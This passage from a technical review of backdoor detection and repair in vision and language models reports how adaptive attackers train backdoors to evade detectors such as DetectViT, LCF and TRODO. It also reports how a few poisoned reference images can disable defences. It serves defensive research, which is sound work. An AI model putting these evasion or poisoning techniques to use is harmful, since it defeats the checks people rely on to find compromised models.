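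Hong and colleagues proposed giving less weight to suspicious pictures, which they identify by shuffling the channels in the original model's last layers. Shuffling usually changes ordinary classifications but tends not to change those caused by a backdoor. They also train the student to resist perturbations that change many of its answers at once. With the photograph patches, these steps cut attack success to 14.5% for the first trigger and 21.8% for the second. Clean accuracy hardly changed for the first trigger but fell from 82.3% to 62.3% for the second.

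In *Clean Data Can Still Carry Backdoors*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026) confirmed that distillation on clean in-distribution data removes conventional triggers, but found that backdoors tied to naturally common patterns can survive.

A small matched sample can still be very effective. In *Purifying Backdoored Large Vision-Language Models by Removing Hijacked Directions*, Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) briefly fine-tune the public base model on 64 clean examples and compare the resulting weight changes with those in the suspect model. They then remove the main directions of change that appear only in the suspect model. On a backdoored LLaVA-1.5, this reduced attack success to 0%, while CLP left it at 59.8% and fine-tuning on 1,000 clean examples left it at 98.4%. Their explanation for why so few examples suffice assumes that they come from the same distribution as the model's fine-tuning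 data.

Two other methods rely on an outside model instead of a reference set. *SemPurify* (2026) uses an image-tagging model to preserve a picture's meaning while it disrupts any trigger, and *From Internal Diagnosis to External Auditing* (2026) uses a vision-language model to check inputs during operation. Like DISTIL's diffusion model, these models spare the defender from collecting clean images, but the defender has to trust the data used to train them.

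## Attackers and contaminated reference sets

Most results so far assume that the attacker ignores the detector and that the reference data is clean. When detector developers trained backdoors to evade their own detectors, the detectors missed more attacks, though some of those attacks also became much less effective. Contaminated reference data can do more damage. In one test, a single poisoned image in a reference set of 100 disabled a detector. Unrelated public data is less likely to contain the attacker's trigger.

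### Attackers who train against the detector

Huang and colleagues tested DetectViT, which looks for abnormal attention patterns, against attackers who tried to lower one or both of the detector's scores while training the backdoor. The last column of the table gives the share of pictures containing the trigger on which the attack works and the detector raises no alarm.

| Attack | Scores the attacker tried to lower | TPR | Attack success | Successful and undetected |
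|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadCLIP | None | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| BadCLIP | Consistency | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| BadCLIP | Both | 0.3% | 14.9% | about 15% |
| BadVision | None | 96% | 99% | at most 4% |
| BadVision | Entropy variance | 0% | 35% | 35% |
| BadVision | Both | 0% | 11% | 11% |

An attacker using BadVision gains overall by suppressing the two scores, although Huang and colleagues conclude that this can't be done without destroying the attack. BadVision's undetected success rose from at most 4% to 35%, and the model's captions for clean pictures hardly got worse. BadViT did fail, because lowering both scores cut the model's clean accuracy from 83.0% to 40.7% and DetectViT still caught every triggered picture. The results for TrojViT didn't change, but this wasn't really an adaptive test, because TrojViT's backdoor is in the final classifier and leaves the encoder, which produces the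 attention scores, unmodified.

The test also used only one set of calibration images, although the choice of images may matter more against such an attacker. On ordinary BadCLIP attacks, a wide margin in the scores made up for poor thresholds. An attacker who lowers the scores removes that margin, so a threshold that is too high leaves more room to evade detection.

Min and colleagues ran a similar test on LCF, which looks for unusual changes between a language model's layers. They trained three backdoors in Llama-3-8B under increasing pressure to keep LCF's score low. The table gives the share of triggered prompts that got past LCF.

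| Pressure to evade LCF | BadNet (a single word) | Sleeper (a longer phrase) | VPI (an instruction) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Weak | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Medium | 15.5% | 2.0% | 0% |
| Strong | 16.5% | 4.0% | 76.5% |

Combining all the layers clearly helped. Under medium pressure, a single-layer version of LCF let through 35% to 98.5% of triggered prompts. But VPI's jump from 0% to 76.5% shows that resistance to medium pressure is a poor predictor of resistance to strong pressure. Min and colleagues suggest that the other two backdoors had reached a limit, beyond which they would stop working reliably. The figures don't establish this, because they don't separate a weaker backdoor from a detected one.

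The LCF attacker followed the defender's procedure with 200 clean examples but ran them through the clean base model, whereas the defender's statistics come from the finished, backdoored model. A better-informed attacker might therefore do more damage. The test also did not include jailbreaks and prompt injections designed to evade LCF, which an attacker could attempt without control over training.

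Mirzaei and colleagues tested two ways to evade TRODO, a scanner that measures how easily unrelated images can raise a model's confidence. On all-to-all backdoors, the more effective one aimed to reduce that rise in confidence, and it lowered accuracy from 87.5% to 75.9%. The printed formula would increase the rise instead, but the drop in accuracy suggests a misprint. On all-to-one backdoors, accuracy fell at worst from 90.7% to 85.3%. Accuracy averages over clean and backdoored models, so the drop in detection may be larger. If half the models were clean, as in the main test, and the error rate on them stayed the same, the true positive rate on all-to-all backdoors fell by about 23 points.

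Mirzaei and colleagues attribute TRODO's resilience to the random distortions it applies to its probe images, which make the images hard to anticipate. But they tested only the version that uses distorted ID images, not TRODO-Zero, which uses a public dataset.

### Does it help to keep the reference data secret?

Unlike these tests, *Backdoor Detection through Replicated Execution of Outsourced Training* (Jia, Wyllie and colleagues, 2025) compares an attacker who has the defender's exact reference data with one who has to guess it. In its method, a client asks several cloud providers to carry out the same stretch of training and looks for providers whose models behave differently. The client compares two models by their predictions on randomly masked versions of some reference points. In the main tests, half of the 16 providers in each run planted backdoors, and the method judged 239 of 240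 providers correctly.

The adaptive attackers then trained their backdoored models to imitate a clean one on masked images. Some knew the exact reference points, while others used similar images from the training set. Exact knowledge brought the backdoored models closer to the clean ones, but by less than one standard deviation, and both groups of backdoored models remained distinguishable from clean models. Jia and colleagues suspect the effect was small because they used well-curated academic datasets, so the attacker's guesses came from nearly the same distribution as the real reference points.

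If that explanation is right, keeping the reference data secret adds little when it is easy to guess, but might help when it is unusual. Popular OOD datasets are easy to guess. DetectViT uses iNaturalist by default, and TRODO-Zero uses Tiny ImageNet. A defender could choose a less obvious dataset, but this risks lowering the accuracy of scanners that use the images as probes, since TRODO's accuracy varied by up to 24 points with the choice of dataset.

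What an attacker can do with the reference data also depends on how the defence uses it. DetectViT's attention scores don't depend on the calibration images, so keeping the images secret hides only the thresholds. LCF uses its clean prompts to define the score as well as the threshold, so an attacker who knows the prompts can calculate the score more accurately.

Keeping the test itself secret may matter more. In the mystery shopping scheme, where an authority poses as a customer, Berta and colleagues note that a company can leave out the backdoor if it suspects the order is a test.

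Jia and colleagues found that attackers could evade a comparison of the models' weights, but not one based on their behaviour. This is a concern for scanners that only inspect weights. *Weight space Detection of Backdoors in LoRA Adapters* (2026) describes such a scanner. It assumes an attacker who doesn't adapt to the scanner, and calls robustness to adaptive attackers an open problem.

### When the trusted set contains attacks

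The method in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* tolerates some contamination. It makes many small random changes to a model's weights and records how the loss on each input rises and falls. If $\ell_x$ is the resulting series of losses for a new input $x$, and $D$ is the trusted set, the simplest version of the score is the average correlation

$$S(x)=\frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{z\in D}\mathrm{corr}(\ell_x,\ell_z).$$

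A clean input tends to rely on the same parts of the model as the trusted examples, so its loss moves with theirs. A triggered input relies on other parts, so it scores lower. In the contamination test, some of the trusted images for a CIFAR-10 model carried a trigger. The table gives the AUROC for the simple average and for a version that averages within each class and keeps the highest average.

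| Trusted set | Average over all images | Best-matching class |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | 0.984 | 0.997 |
| 1% with the attacker's trigger | 0.979 | 0.988 |
| 2% with the attacker's trigger | 0.971 | 0.968 |
| 5% with the attacker's trigger | 0.931 | 0.878 |
| 5% with a different trigger | 0.983 | 0.997 |
| Strong noise on every image | 0.985 | 0.717 |

The simple average is robust because a triggered input can match only the few contaminated images, which contribute little to the total. The class-based version is more fragile, presumably because one misleading class can determine the score. A different backdoor had little effect on either version because it relies on another part of the model.

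Attacks in a calibration set push the detector's threshold upwards, and AUROC does not measure the resulting damage. *Robust Conformal Outlier Detection under Contaminated Reference Data* (2025) measured this effect for a general outlier detector. As contamination rose from 1% to 5%, the FPR fell from 2.7% to 1.6% and the TPR from 36.8% to 29.0%. Removing all the outliers from the 5% set would have given an FPR of 3.0% and a TPR of about 40%.

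Automatically cleaning the set by trimming the most suspicious-looking reference examples raised the FPR to 5.4%, because it also removed unusual but legitimate ones. Using labels to decide which examples to trim kept the FPR at 2.2% and recovered some of the lost detections, for a TPR of about 35%. Using only a small verified set gave a TPR of about 26%, which was worse than using the contaminated set.

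Methods that train on the trusted set can fail much more abruptly. *META-SIFT* (Zeng, Pan and colleagues, 2022) tested several of them against standard attacks. A detector that looks for traces of triggers in an image's frequencies found 99.95% of poisoned images when it had 100 clean examples. Replacing one of the 100 with a poisoned image cut this to 3.11%. Contaminating 1% of the set lowered the AUROC of MNTD, the scanner that trains shadow models, from 0.999 to 0.628. For the repair method I-BAU, eight poisoned images in 1,000 raised the attack's success rate after repair from 12.6% to 81.8%.

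*GARD* (2026), a more recent repair method for models that match pictures with text, is similarly sensitive. It uses 20,000 images, 20 from each of 1,000 classes. Adding one triggered image, labelled as the attacker's target class, raised BadCLIP's success rate after repair from 0.8% to 19.0%, and adding two raised it to 68.7%. Although one image is a tiny share of the set, it is about 5% of its class. The model's accuracy on clean images stayed near 60%, so an ordinary accuracy test would not have revealed the problem.

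Checking images by eye is an unreliable safeguard. Zeng and colleagues found that people were good at spotting poisoned images with wrong labels, though they still missed many. When the labels were correct and the changes subtle, people did little better than random selection. Zeng and colleagues propose an automatic method that splits the data in two so that a model trained on the first part does as badly as possible on the second. It selected entirely clean subsets under a wide range of attacks, but it relies on poisoned data differing from clean data in a way that raises the model's loss on the second part.

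### Why unrelated data is less likely to contain the trigger

A reference set drawn from local traffic matches the deployment distribution, but it may contain attacks. If one prompt in 1,000 is an attack, a random sample of 200 has an 18% chance of containing at least one, and a sample of 1,000 has a 63% chance. Held-out training data has a similar weakness, because whoever poisoned the training set may have poisoned the held-out part.

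To contaminate an unrelated public dataset, the attacker would have to tamper with it separately and guess that the defender would use it. Photographs of plants collected years before the attack are very unlikely to contain the attacker's designed patch. They may contain other people's triggers, but the functional attribution results suggest that those do little harm. This lower risk of contamination is an argument for OOD data, especially for methods that a few poisoned examples can disable. The argument is weaker for faint triggers, which ordinary image noise can resemble, and for datasets so popular that attackers have a reason to poison them.

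A defender can also combine public data with local traffic. A threshold set on public data may raise too many false alarms on local traffic, but it can identify the local inputs that most need checking. Once someone has removed the confirmed attacks, the defender can set the final threshold on the remaining local inputs, including the harmless ones that exceeded the first threshold.

### Triggers made of natural features

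Public data loses much of this advantage when the trigger is an ordinary object. *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain* (2025), a survey, gives the example of a face-recognition system with a backdoor that responds to a certain pair of glasses. Someone can wear the glasses, so the attacker doesn't need to alter the photograph. According to the survey, filtering inputs or removing patches often fails against such triggers because they look like normal parts of a picture.

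Huang and colleagues say that DetectViT can't catch backdoors activated by natural features foreign to the training data because, without a crafted trigger, the poisoned images are indistinguishable from clean ones. Calibrating on different images would change the thresholds but would not help the detector tell the two apart.

Natural triggers also make it harder to define a clean reference set. A photograph of someone wearing the attacker's chosen glasses would pass any inspection, yet it activates the backdoor. In an unlabelled calibration set, it could act like a contaminated example. In a labelled test set, it could expose the backdoor, because the model would misidentify the person. Photographs of plants avoid this contamination but can't expose the backdoor in this way.

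Matched reference data can help with some of these triggers. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* tests detectors on a language model that insults the user if a short biography in the prompt describes a software engineer. The functional attribution method had an AUROC of 0.982, while two detectors based on Mahalanobis distance scored 0.554 and 0.581. The trusted examples were held-out clean data, so they presumably included biographies of people in other jobs. This result may overstate how well the method detects the trigger, because it scores the model's own answer, and every triggered answer was the same three-word insult, which could look unusual whatever had caused it.

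*SCR*, which searches a training set for poisoned images, is less exposed to this objection because it examines the images' internal features. With 30 clean images per class, it approximates the features $h$ of each suspect image by a weighted average of the features $h_j$ of clean images from the same class. It then examines the remainder,

$$r=h-\sum_j\alpha_jh_j,\qquad \alpha_j\ge0,\quad \sum_j\alpha_j=1 .$$

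An unusual but legitimate image may leave a large remainder, so SCR checks for a shift that many images in a class share. Its tests covered up to twelve attacks per dataset, including one that uses natural attributes as triggers. The average TPR was above 99.5% on each of three datasets, so the TPR for that attack must have been at least 94%. The average FPR was below 2%.

SCR depends on close matches between the suspect and reference images. Plant photographs could not account for the ordinary features of a face, so every face would leave a large remainder.
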